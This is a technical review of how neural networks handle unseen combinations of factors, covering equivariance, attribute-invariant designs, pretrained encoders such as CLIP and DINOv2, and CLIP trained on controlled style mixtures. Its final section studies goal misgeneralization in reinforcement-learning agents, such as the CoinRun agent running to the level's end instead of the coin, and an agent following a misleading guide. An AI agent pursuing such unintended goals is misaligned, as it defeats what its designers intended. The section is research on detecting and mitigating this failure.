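The guarantee can even cover values that never occur in training. The extrapolation split for 3D Shapes withholds hues 8 and 9 of the floor, wall and object. Suppose that shifting every pixel's hue by one step gave exactly the image of the same room with all three hues moved one step around the circle. A network equivariant to these ten shifts would be right about a withheld combination of hues if some shift moved all three into the range 0 to 7 and the network was right about the shifted image. At least four shifts always meet the first condition, because each hue rules out only two of the ten. The rule ρ also supplies the step from hue 9 back to hue 0. None of the 17 methods in the benchmark had this symmetry built in,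 and any part of the image with a fixed colour would break it.

### What the guarantee requires

To build in a symmetry, the designer has to know the transformation and how it affects the correct answer. Building in the wrong symmetry discards information. A network that is invariant to half turns, for instance, must give 6 and 9 the same answer. The symmetry group must also be large enough to be useful. The orientations in dSprites are about nine degrees apart, so quarter turns link each one to only three others. The network has to learn the orientations in between from data.

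The transformation must also act on the image itself, so that g·x can be computed from the pixels of x alone.

Finally, the pixel grid and the borders of the image can break the symmetry. A quarter turn of a square image only rearranges its pixels. After a 45-degree turn, the old pixels fall between the new ones, so the program has to blend neighbouring values, and the corners, about 17% of the picture, are cut off. Two such turns therefore do not exactly reproduce a quarter turn.

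Shifts have similar problems. If a heart moves past the right edge, shifting the image back does not restore it. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that movements in dSprites form a group only if a shape that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, which does not happen in the real world. Convolutional networks also tend to reduce the resolution through their layers. A layer that keeps every second position responds consistently only to shifts by an even number of pixels. After five such layers, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, half the width of a dSprites image.

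### Turning an object in depth

Turning a solid object violates the second requirement. A photograph of a mug with its handle hidden behind it can look the same as a photograph of a cup without a handle, but the two objects look different after half a turn. The same photograph would then have two correct turned versions, and no rule that uses only the pixels can choose between them. The expression g·x is therefore undefined, and the guarantee cannot be stated.

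If every image in a dataset determines its factors, there is a rule for changing the angle in an image. A program could identify the factors, change the angle and render the scene again. But identifying the factors requires inverting the renderer, which is what the network is supposed to learn.

Schott and colleagues mention this difficulty with MPI3D, where a model has to guess the hidden parts of an object from assumptions about its symmetry. They suggest it as one reason the dataset is harder than dSprites and 3D Shapes.

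Rotation in the image plane acts on pixels, but it does not correspond to any factor in MPI3D. A photograph turned on its side shows a robot arm in a sideways box, which never occurs in the dataset, so this symmetry guarantees nothing about the withheld combinations. Moving one of the arm's joints can change where the object appears and which side of it faces the camera. Changing the camera's height moves everything in the picture, and when Schott and colleagues put one factor at a time outside its training range, camera height had a large effect on performance.

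### Rotation-equivariant networks in the benchmark

The rotation-equivariant network in the 17-method benchmark, like the other networks without pretraining, had an R² score of no more than 0.22 on MPI3D extrapolation.

It also had trouble with familiar combinations. On the random split of dSprites with limited rotations, most other models scored near-perfectly, but it did not. Schott and colleagues traced the errors to the horizontal and vertical positions, and they suspect that convolutions pass on position information poorly.

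Limiting the rotations also makes this symmetry of little use, because a quarter turn gives any heart in the restricted dataset an orientation that the dataset no longer includes. The symmetry is more useful in the full version, but a quarter turn of the whole image changes three factors at once. For example, a heart near the right edge moves near the top edge, which changes its horizontal position, vertical position and orientation.

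By a rough count, 46% of the test images in the composition split for the full dSprites are quarter-turn rotations of a training image. In most of these, the shape lies near the far edge of a position range or has an orientation one or more quarter turns away from the lowest four. The other 54% are not quarter-turn rotations of any training image, so even a perfectly equivariant network would have a guarantee for less than half of this test.

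### Learning a symmetry from partial data

A network without built-in symmetry might still learn one. If it is trained on many objects in every pose, it could learn how turning an object changes its image and apply this to an object shown in only a few poses.

A simple calculation shows how this can fail. A kernel method predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images, and very wide networks behave much like kernel methods under some training conditions. Suppose the training set contains the letter L (labeled +1) in all four poses and the letter T (labeled −1) in three. The test image is T in the fourth pose. The table shows the kernel method's exact prediction for two sets of similarities, where identical images have a similarity of 1.

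| Same letter, different pose | Different letter, same pose | Different letter, different pose | Prediction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | L (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.63 | T (right) |

In the first row, the only training image that resembles the test image is L in the same pose, so the method predicts L. Adding more letters in all four poses would not help, because each would be another wrong letter that resembles the test image. In the second row, the method succeeds because T looks similar in different poses. It has learned nothing about turning that it could transfer from L to T.

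A model's architecture determines which images it treats as similar. For example, a convolutional network that pools its features over the whole image treats shifted copies of a shape as nearly identical.

Real networks also change their features during training, so this calculation does not set a limit on what they can learn. Madan and colleagues found that networks improved with more pairings of object and viewpoint, but the added pairings included new views of the withheld objects, so the improvement does not show that networks transfer knowledge of rotation from one object to another.

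### Learning the transformations explicitly

Zhang and colleagues train separate networks to transform images when no exact rule is available. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose basic changes for each factor, such as moving a shape one step to the right or turning a square into an ellipse.
2. For each change, find training images that differ only in that factor, and train a network α to turn one into the other.
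3. Penalize inconsistencies. Five one-step moves must have the same result as one five-step move. Moving a shape and then changing it must have the same result as doing so in the opposite order.
4. Train the predictor on the transformed images too. When α moves a shape one step to the right, the predicted position must increase by one and the predicted shape must stay the same.

The method does not require every change to be reversible. This suits factors such as size, since enlarging the largest object should not turn it into the smallest. Changes to different factors can also be combined, so the number of transformations to learn grows with the sum of the number of changes to each factor, while the number of combinations grows with the product.

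The first test of the method used handwritten digits in five colours, which make 50 combinations. The table gives the percentage of digits in withheld combinations that each method identified correctly. The invariance-based methods train a network to represent every colour in the same way, and the table shows only the best of the four tested. MixStyle, an existing method, mixes the visual styles of training images, which changes the colours of the digits.

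| Training combinations | Ordinary training | Best invariance-based method | MixStyle | Learned transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14: all red digits, and zeros in all colours | 56.7 | 82.3 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| 15: three digits in each colour | 47.1 | 49.7 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| 25 at random | 91.1 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| 45 at random | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 |

The methods that change the images made a large difference when training included few combinations and almost none when it included 45 of the 50 combinations. Invariance-based methods helped little when each colour occurred with only three digits, probably because different colours then occur with different digits, so forcing the colours' representations to match also removes differences between the digits.

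MixStyle did nearly as well as the learned transformations here, but its advantage depends on the factor. On dSprites, which has no colours to mix, MixStyle got the shape wrong in 59.9% of images, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. Random guessing among the three shapes would be wrong 66.7% of the time. Learned transformations reduced the error to 14.4% without the consistency penalties in step 3 and to 4.6% with them. Zhang and colleagues learned these transformations from only 830 of the 184,320 images with orientations up to 90 degrees.

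The predictor on dSprites was a small multilayer perceptron, the weakest type of architecture in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how much a good convolutional network would gain.

The consistency penalties also address a problem with an older approach, which trains one network to make a change and another to undo it. When this approach changed the floor in 3D Shapes from red to orange, it also changed the wall and the object. The second network changed everything back, so the final image matched the original and didn't reveal the unwanted changes.

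A learned transformation lacks the exact guarantee of a built-in symmetry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes exact equality, while the trained network α only approximates g·x. They also found that the transformations for size and orientation could distort the shape. When several changes are chained, α may have to transform images of combinations it has never seen. The method also needs pairs of images that differ in exactly one known factor, which are easy to find in a complete grid but rare among ordinary photographs.

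### Separate networks for each factor

Camposampiero and colleagues apply the idea of invariance to the factors themselves. The shape output should stay the same when only the size or colour changes:

f_shape(g·x) = f_shape(x) for every g that changes only other factors

Attribute invariance means that a network's output for one factor does not depend on the other factors. If it held exactly, it would solve the problem of new combinations. Suppose a network has trained on small hearts and large squares but not on large hearts. If it recognizes the shape of a small heart and its shape output does not depend on size, it must also recognize the shape of a large heart. Likewise, if it recognizes the size of a large square and its size output does not depend on shape, it must also recognize the size of a large heart.

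A designer cannot build in invariance to an object's colour or size as easily as invariance to quarter turns. Recolouring an object requires knowing which pixels belong to it, and enlarging it requires knowing its outline. The researchers therefore restrict how the factors share the network's weights.

The explicitly disentangled design has a complete network for each factor. Attribute Invariant Networks are a smaller version, in which each factor has its own first convolutional layer and output layer. The factors share the weights of the layers in between, but the model processes each factor's features separately.

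The next table compares the exact-match accuracy of both designs with that of an ordinary ResNet-18 on the c = 1 split, which withholds pairings of values.

| Dataset | Factors | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant | Extra parameters | Separate networks | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 11.3% | 66.2% | 6.4% | 76.1% | 3 times |
| Cars3D | 3 | 33.9% | 43.9% | 6.4% | 46.7% | 3 times |
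| CLEVR | 4 | 24.7% | 54.3% | about 9.6% | 54.0% | 4 times |
| MPI3D | 6 | 41.6% | 54.0% | 16% | 70.8% | 6 times |

Camposampiero and colleagues report the additional parameters only as a range, from 6.4% for three factors to 16% for six. The values for individual datasets assume that each factor after the first adds 3.2%, which fits both ends of the range. They also say that using separate networks adds 300% to 600%, but this appears to be the total size relative to one network, since six networks would add only 500%.

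Attribute Invariant Networks improved accuracy by an average of 23.4 percentage points over ResNet-18. The gain ranged from 10 points on Cars3D to 55 on I-RAVEN. On CLEVR, they did as well as separate networks while using about a quarter of the parameters. On MPI3D, they achieved less than half of the separate networks' improvement.

Sharing layers saves parameters but not computation, because the model runs the shared layers once for each factor. Choosing a different ordinary network can also be as effective. On MPI3D, a DenseNet with 161 layers scored 57.9%, slightly more than the Attribute Invariant Network, but no ordinary network scored above 39.4% on CLEVR.

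Separate networks helped most when pairings were missing from training. On MPI3D, their advantage over ResNet-18 was 29 points at c = 1 but only one point at c = 5, where training included every combination of five values. This supports the idea that sharing weights encourages a network to learn pairings of values as units.

### What the theorem covers

Camposampiero and colleagues prove a theorem about Attribute Invariant Networks, but it concerns the updates during training and not the network's outputs. If hᵢ is the first layer for factor i, and L is the error in predicting a different factor j, then

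∇L(yⱼ, fⱼ(x)) = 0 with respect to the weights of hᵢ

An error about colour never changes the first layer for shape, because the colour output does not use that layer. The theorem does not cover the shared layers, which still change in response to errors about every factor.

The theorem also does not prevent the shape output from depending on colour or size. If large hearts are missing from training, the shape network can still learn to use size as a clue to shape, because every update behind this shortcut comes from an error in predicting shape. Completely separate networks can learn the same shortcut. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independence between the factors.

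Their results confirm that the outputs are not invariant. On MPI3D, separate networks identified all six factors correctly in 99.7% of images of familiar combinations, but in 70.8% of images of withheld combinations in the c = 1 test. Every individual value in that test also occurs in training, so true attribute invariance would have made the two accuracies almost equal. If errors on the six factors were independent, 70.8% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each factor, so the separate networks came fairly close to invariance.

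## Large pretrained vision models on held-out combinations

A network trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen large red hearts, so leaving them out of a later training set does not make them new to the network. Researchers who test such networks usually freeze them and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to their features. The probe trains on images of some combinations of factor values and is tested on the others, which are unseen by the probe, though the network may have seen them in pretraining.

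If the probe succeeds, the features encode a factor in much the same way across combinations, but the network may have learned this from images of the combinations withheld from the probe. If the probe fails, the features for those combinations may be arranged differently, or the probe may have learned a shortcut, such as ruling out hearts whenever the object is large.

### Which factors the features separate

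Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested four frozen networks on their grids of n values and k partners. One was a ResNet-50 trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet. Two were trained on images without labels, a ResNet-50 with DINO and a large vision transformer with its successor, DINOv2. The fourth was a transformer from CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its caption get similar codes.

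They first checked how well the features fit a linear factorization, using only two training partners per value:

1. Average the features of all training images of each combination.
2. Find one vector for each factor value, so that the vectors for red and square, for example, add up to the average for red squares.
3. Compare the features of a new image with these vectors to predict its two values.

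Suppose one feature averages 5 for red squares, 7 for red ellipses and 4 for blue ellipses. It is 3 lower for blue ellipses than for red ones, so a linear factorization predicts an average of 2 for blue squares. If the network's features for blue squares are far from this prediction, the method can misclassify them.

No network was perfect, but on every dataset the best one exceeded 90% on at least one factor. All four networks exceeded 90% on the background in PUG's renderings of animals. CLIP did best on colours, including object hue in 3D Shapes, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. CLIP may have done best on colours because captions often mention them and rarely mention angles, but the experiment did not test this. On the MPI3D photographs, all the networks were nearly perfect on object colour and worse on object shape.

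Predictions from the same pretrained network can be accurate for one factor in new combinations and poor for another, so a single score for pretrained models would hide these differences.

### Accuracy still rises with coverage

Uselis and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, which do not assume a linear factorization. Some were linear, and others had one or two hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on unseen combinations in FunnySprites, the dataset of irregular shapes, for a linear probe and a probe with two hidden layers.

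| Frozen network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| Transformer, DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| Transformer, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

All four networks improved as the probe was trained on more combinations. With perfectly linear features, two partners for each of the 14 values, or 14% of the grid, would have been enough. DINOv2, the best of the four, scored about 70% with a quarter of the grid.

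On FunnySprites, whether the pretrained networks outperformed a ResNet-50 trained from scratch depended on the probe, although the researchers conclude that all of them consistently did. The ResNet-50 scored 80.1% at the highest coverage. With a linear probe, only DINOv2 clearly beat that score, and CLIP fell short of it. With a probe that had hidden layers, all four pretrained networks beat it, although the ImageNet network did so by only two points. The gap between the two kinds of probe also shows that some of the information about the factors is not arranged linearly.

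The two ResNet-50s were both trained on ImageNet photographs, one with category labels and one without. With the larger probe, the one trained without labels scored 10 points higher at the highest coverage. This may be because training on category labels leads a network to discard details that don't help classify the object, such as its orientation.

As with the network trained from scratch, the researchers chose checkpoints by accuracy on the test combinations, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

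### The geometry of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues measured how close many more encoders come to a linear factorization. They tested several families of CLIP models, three generations of DINO, and SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but uses a different training loss. Their main datasets were dSprites, MPI3D and PUG's animals.

They found the vector for each factor value by averaging the features of all images with that value, after subtracting the overall mean. They then measured how well sums of these vectors reproduced the features, using the same R² for linearity they had applied to networks trained from scratch, with two changes. First, they kept only the directions that the probes use, because an encoder also stores information unrelated to the factors in the grid. Second, they rescaled the features so that a few directions with large variation could not dominate the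 score.

| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear factorization | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Average cosine between directions for different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

On each dataset, every pretrained encoder had a higher R² than the untrained one. The R² ranges overlap only because they cover several datasets. Directions for different factors were close to perpendicular, since a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. Directions for the same factor had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55.

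An R² of 0.5 means the sums leave half of the variation unexplained. Networks trained from scratch on more than three quarters of a grid scored above 0.8, but without the two changes, so the scores are not comparable.

For ordered factors such as size, four or fewer dimensions, and often just two, captured most of the variation between their vectors. Categorical factors such as shape needed more. In DINOv3's features for dSprites, moving an object up and changing its shape each shifted the features in a nearly constant direction, and the two directions were almost perpendicular.

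Uselis and colleagues then compared this structure with accuracy. They trained linear probes on a random 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three datasets, and the untrained encoder had both the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. The correlation held when they varied the share of combinations used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also held on PUG and on ImageNet-AO, a collection of object and attribute pairs, when they replaced the trained probes with text descriptions.

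This result supports a link between linear structure and generalization, but it is weaker evidence than the range of encoders suggests. An encoder could have both higher R² and better accuracy for another reason, such as clearer features for every factor. The two measures are also not independent, because R² is computed along directions taken from the probes.

The test is also mild because, like the random split in the 17-method benchmark, it rarely leaves out a whole pairing of values. Even a random 0.1% of the complete MPI3D grid would include about 29 images of each pairing of object shape and colour. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a linear structure helps when a whole pairing is missing.

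The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, generalization requires linear and perpendicular features. The theorem applies to probes trained on different parts of the grid with a fixed encoder, and does not explain how pretraining produces this structure. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of factor values cannot capture which attribute belongs to which object. An encoder could have a perfect linear code for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" and still not represent which object is red.

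### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. This appears to contradict the conclusion about pretraining from the study above, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Uselis and colleagues, 2025 | Camposampiero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | frozen | fine-tuned |
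| Pretraining | ImageNet labels, DINO, CLIP | ImageNet labels |
| Pretrained architectures | ResNet-50, large transformers | ResNet-101, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 |
| Withheld pairings | spread evenly over the grid | values at the top of each range |
| Correct answer | each factor scored separately, then averaged | every factor must be right |
| Choice of checkpoint | accuracy on unseen combinations | accuracy on familiar combinations |

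Scoring and checkpoint selection are unlikely explanations, because each study applied the same rules to its pretrained networks and its networks trained from scratch. A stricter score lowers all the results but would not normally change which kind of network does better. The choice of checkpoint could change that only if accuracy on unseen combinations fell much more during training for one kind than for the other.

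The choice of pretrained networks probably explains part of the difference. The large CLIP and DINOv2 transformers did best across the datasets in the first study, but Camposampiero and colleagues tested neither. The closest match between the studies is the ImageNet ResNet-50, whose advantage on FunnySprites was at most two points. The results for ImageNet labels may therefore differ little, since the labels helped only slightly in one study and hurt in the other.

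Freezing the encoder may explain the remaining difference. Fine-tuning updates the encoder on the incomplete grid, so if the training set has no large hearts, the encoder may start to mix shape with size even if pretraining had kept them apart. When the encoder is frozen, only the probe can learn this shortcut.

This could explain why fine-tuning removes the benefit of pretraining, but not why a fine-tuned network would perform worse than one trained from scratch. Image size may contribute. Networks pretrained on ImageNet usually learn from images 224 pixels wide, while Camposampiero and colleagues resized most of their images to 64 pixels. Features that suit large photographs may be a poor starting point for small images.

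The choice of which combinations to hold out could also affect the results. Spreading them evenly over the grid removes the same number of combinations for each value of a factor, while holding out only combinations of high values removes several for a few values and none for the rest. The second split makes it easier for a model to learn that certain values never occur together.

The results are compatible because one study tested whether existing features suit a new probe, while the other tested whether pretrained weights are a good starting point for further training. Neither study isolates the effect of freezing. An experimenter could do so by comparing a frozen ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, the same model fine-tuned, and the same architecture trained from scratch, with the same split and the same rule for choosing checkpoints.

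### Training CLIP on a controlled mixture

Testing whether CLIP can handle new combinations requires controlling its training data, so Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* Their two factors were object class and visual style, which they call the domain. For example, a model might train on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, then have to recognize sketches of dogs.

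Every training set contained captioned photographs of all the classes. The researchers added different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw doodles, and kept the sets similar in size. The next table gives each model's accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of classes. Only the last model was trained on sketches of those classes.

| Sketches in training | Other drawn styles in training | Accuracy |
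|---|---|---|
| none | no | 19.5% |
| other classes that are possible answers | no | 19.2% |
| classes that are not possible answers | no | 27.1% |
| none | yes | 30.1% |
| other classes that are possible answers | yes | 28.1% |
| classes that are not possible answers | yes | 36.9% |
| all classes, including the tested ones | yes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles helped considerably, because the models could see the tested classes as paintings or clip art. Adding sketches of only some classes was slightly worse than adding no sketches at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were learning a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain classes, a model can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, and will then choose one of them for a sketch of something else, such as a dog.

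To check this, they replaced these sketches with ones of objects that were not among the possible answers. The models could still learn what sketches look like, but the shortcut no longer led them to a wrong answer on the list. Accuracy rose by about 8 points without the other styles and 9 points with them. The new sketches came from a different dataset, so their content and drawing style may have contributed to the gain. Even so, this result is more direct evidence than the below-chance scores on dSprites that networks learn to treat missing pairings as impossible.

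The best model that had not seen sketches of the tested classes closed 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on everything. For clip art, a model trained on the other styles and on clip art of some classes scored 27.6%, compared with 36.6% when its training set also included clip art of the tested classes.

The main models used a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the findings held with two transformer encoders, with SigLIP's loss, and with two larger photograph collections. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved as styles were added, but CLIP consistently did better.

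### When a style stays separate

Quickdraw, which consists of rough doodles, was an exception. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes identified 50.7% of the doodles from those classes but only 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. The model could evidently recognize doodles, so their crudeness does not explain the failure.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem, because half of them named the style, which might have encouraged CLIP to group the doodles together instead of matching each one to its object. They trained another model with captions that never mentioned the style. Its final representations of doodles were closer to those of other images of the same class, but its accuracy on the unseen classes was even lower, at 0.7%.

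For each class and style, they then identified the neurons in this second model that most influenced the prediction and traced which earlier neurons affected those. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and their intermediate features were less similar too. Doodles scored 0.218 on a measure of how similar the networks of influential neurons were, while the other styles scored 0.268.

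This suggests the model processes doodles along a partly separate route, which works only for classes it has seen as doodles. The final codes can look well aligned even when the steps that produce them are not. But the difference in similarity is modest, and the researchers did not alter the route to test whether accuracy would improve.

### Removing and counting web images

Kempf and colleagues trained their models on sets of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far smaller than the web datasets used to train popular CLIP models. They could not repeat the experiment at that scale, but they cite two 2024 studies led by Mayilvahanan that removed images from LAION. In one, removing everything except natural images reduced CLIP's generalization to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. In the other, removing near-duplicates of the test sketches from 200 million images reduced performance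 only slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP still succeeded there by combining familiar classes with a familiar style, but they acknowledge that other factors could explain the result.

Another approach is to count how often concepts occur in the pretraining data. Uselis and colleagues cite Udandarao and colleagues (2024) and Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, as linking performance to these frequencies. In tests on web images, CLIP may fail on a new pairing simply because one of its parts was rare in training. The grids with n values and k partners avoid this problem for the probe but not for the pretrained encoder.

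## From missing combinations to wrong goals in agents and deployed systems

An agent is a system, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot, that chooses a series of actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the reward always coincides with some other feature of the training environment, the agent may learn to seek that feature instead. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training.

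The argument that connects this failure to missing combinations has four steps:

1. Throughout training, the intended goal occurs together with a companion feature.
2. Pursuing the feature earns as much reward as pursuing the goal, so the training loss cannot distinguish them.
3. Training still produces one particular network. Its architecture, the learning algorithm and chance determine which of the two it pursues.
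4. After training, the goal and the feature occur separately, a combination missing from training. An agent that learned to pursue the feature now does the wrong thing.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle new levels, and put the coin at the far right of every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels. Reaching the coin ends the level, so the agent's experience fills only two cells of this grid:

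| | At the end of the level | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin** | in training, reward of 10 | never in training |
| **No coin** | never in training | in training, no reward |

The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same reward in both filled cells and different rewards in both empty ones, so data from the filled cells can't distinguish them. Uselis and colleagues' grids have the same problem when each value of one factor appears with only one value of the other.

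When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Reach the end" could mean several things, such as moving right or finding the wall at the end. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, which fits "move right". But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

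An agent can also reach the coin without seeking it, because the coin is often in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent reached randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% success rate would look like evidence that the agent had partly learned the goal.

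### How many levels have to separate the two goals

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the levels for each one. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

When only 2% of levels have random coins, the incentive to pursue the coin is small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 59% of those levels, as in the replication, it misses the reward in the other 41%, or about 0.8% of all levels. Over 200 million time steps of training, this difference was evidently enough to change what most agents learned.

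Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) filled the empty cells differently in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placing every training coin at random within the last 20% of the level. The agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level, so the training coins did not have to cover the whole range of positions.

Other games need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept relying on location instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

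Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this threshold in three grid-based games. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there costs reward. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up at least roughly the following share:

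| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

They also prove that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, such an agent can count as fully trained. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

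### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Rare levels have little influence on an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training levels by regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − the agent's reward

An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and up to 1 when it is elsewhere. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, they add at most 0.01 to the average loss, but a program that selects levels by regret will choose them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret earns a reward within ε of the best possible on every mixture of the available levels.

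In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it had an unrealistic advantage because it used the exact value of the best possible reward for each level. In Keys and Chests, when it had to estimate that value from experience, it did worse than ordinary training.

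If none of the initial levels separates the two goals, a program cannot select one that does. The most advanced method still worked in this case if it could edit levels to separate the goals. This remedy therefore requires a simulator that can produce the missing combination and a reward that remains correct for that combination.

### Which feature the agent pursues

We can't predict from the third step of the argument which feature will guide behaviour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour, 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward doesn't define a correct choice here, so the result measures a preference rather than an error.

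Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a much larger scale. They used objects in three colours and four shapes, and trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in successive stages. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, some of which included new colours and shapes.

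To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that chose erratically, or that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would not fit this model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about choices they had never faced in training.

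Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. That result comes from a single pair of objects, so it cannot establish a general preference for colour. Influence also varied among shapes and among colours. A cross was the most influential feature, and black was the least.

Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new object's other feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. Predicting how an agent will behave on a missing combination therefore requires knowing more than the data from its last stage of training.

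### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Most of these environments were designed to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose in an agent built for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a second character often accompanied the agent and always visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it was an efficient way to learn the order.

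The combination missing from training was a guide that went the wrong way. When the researchers introduced such a guide, the agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. They call this a capability failure because the agent no longer navigated competently. With the misleading guide, it had navigated as well as before, but to the wrong places.

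### How far the analogy holds

The reward was correct in CoinRun and in the game with the guide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. The factor experiments also used correct labels, so they resemble goal misgeneralization in this respect.

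A classifier that reports the largest familiar size for every larger object cannot measure the new sizes, whereas the CoinRun agent can still run, jump and avoid monsters but uses these abilities to reach the wrong place. This difference affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

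Langosco and colleagues propose a way to estimate how likely it is that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. In a simple grid, they constructed some paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and others that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. Their method gave the first kind a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed and the second about 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

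The difference in ability is clear for extrapolation but less clear for missing pairings. When Uselis and colleagues' networks misclassified new pairings, their features often still contained the right information. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little further training. By that standard, such a network may well be capable of recognizing the large heart that it misclassifies.

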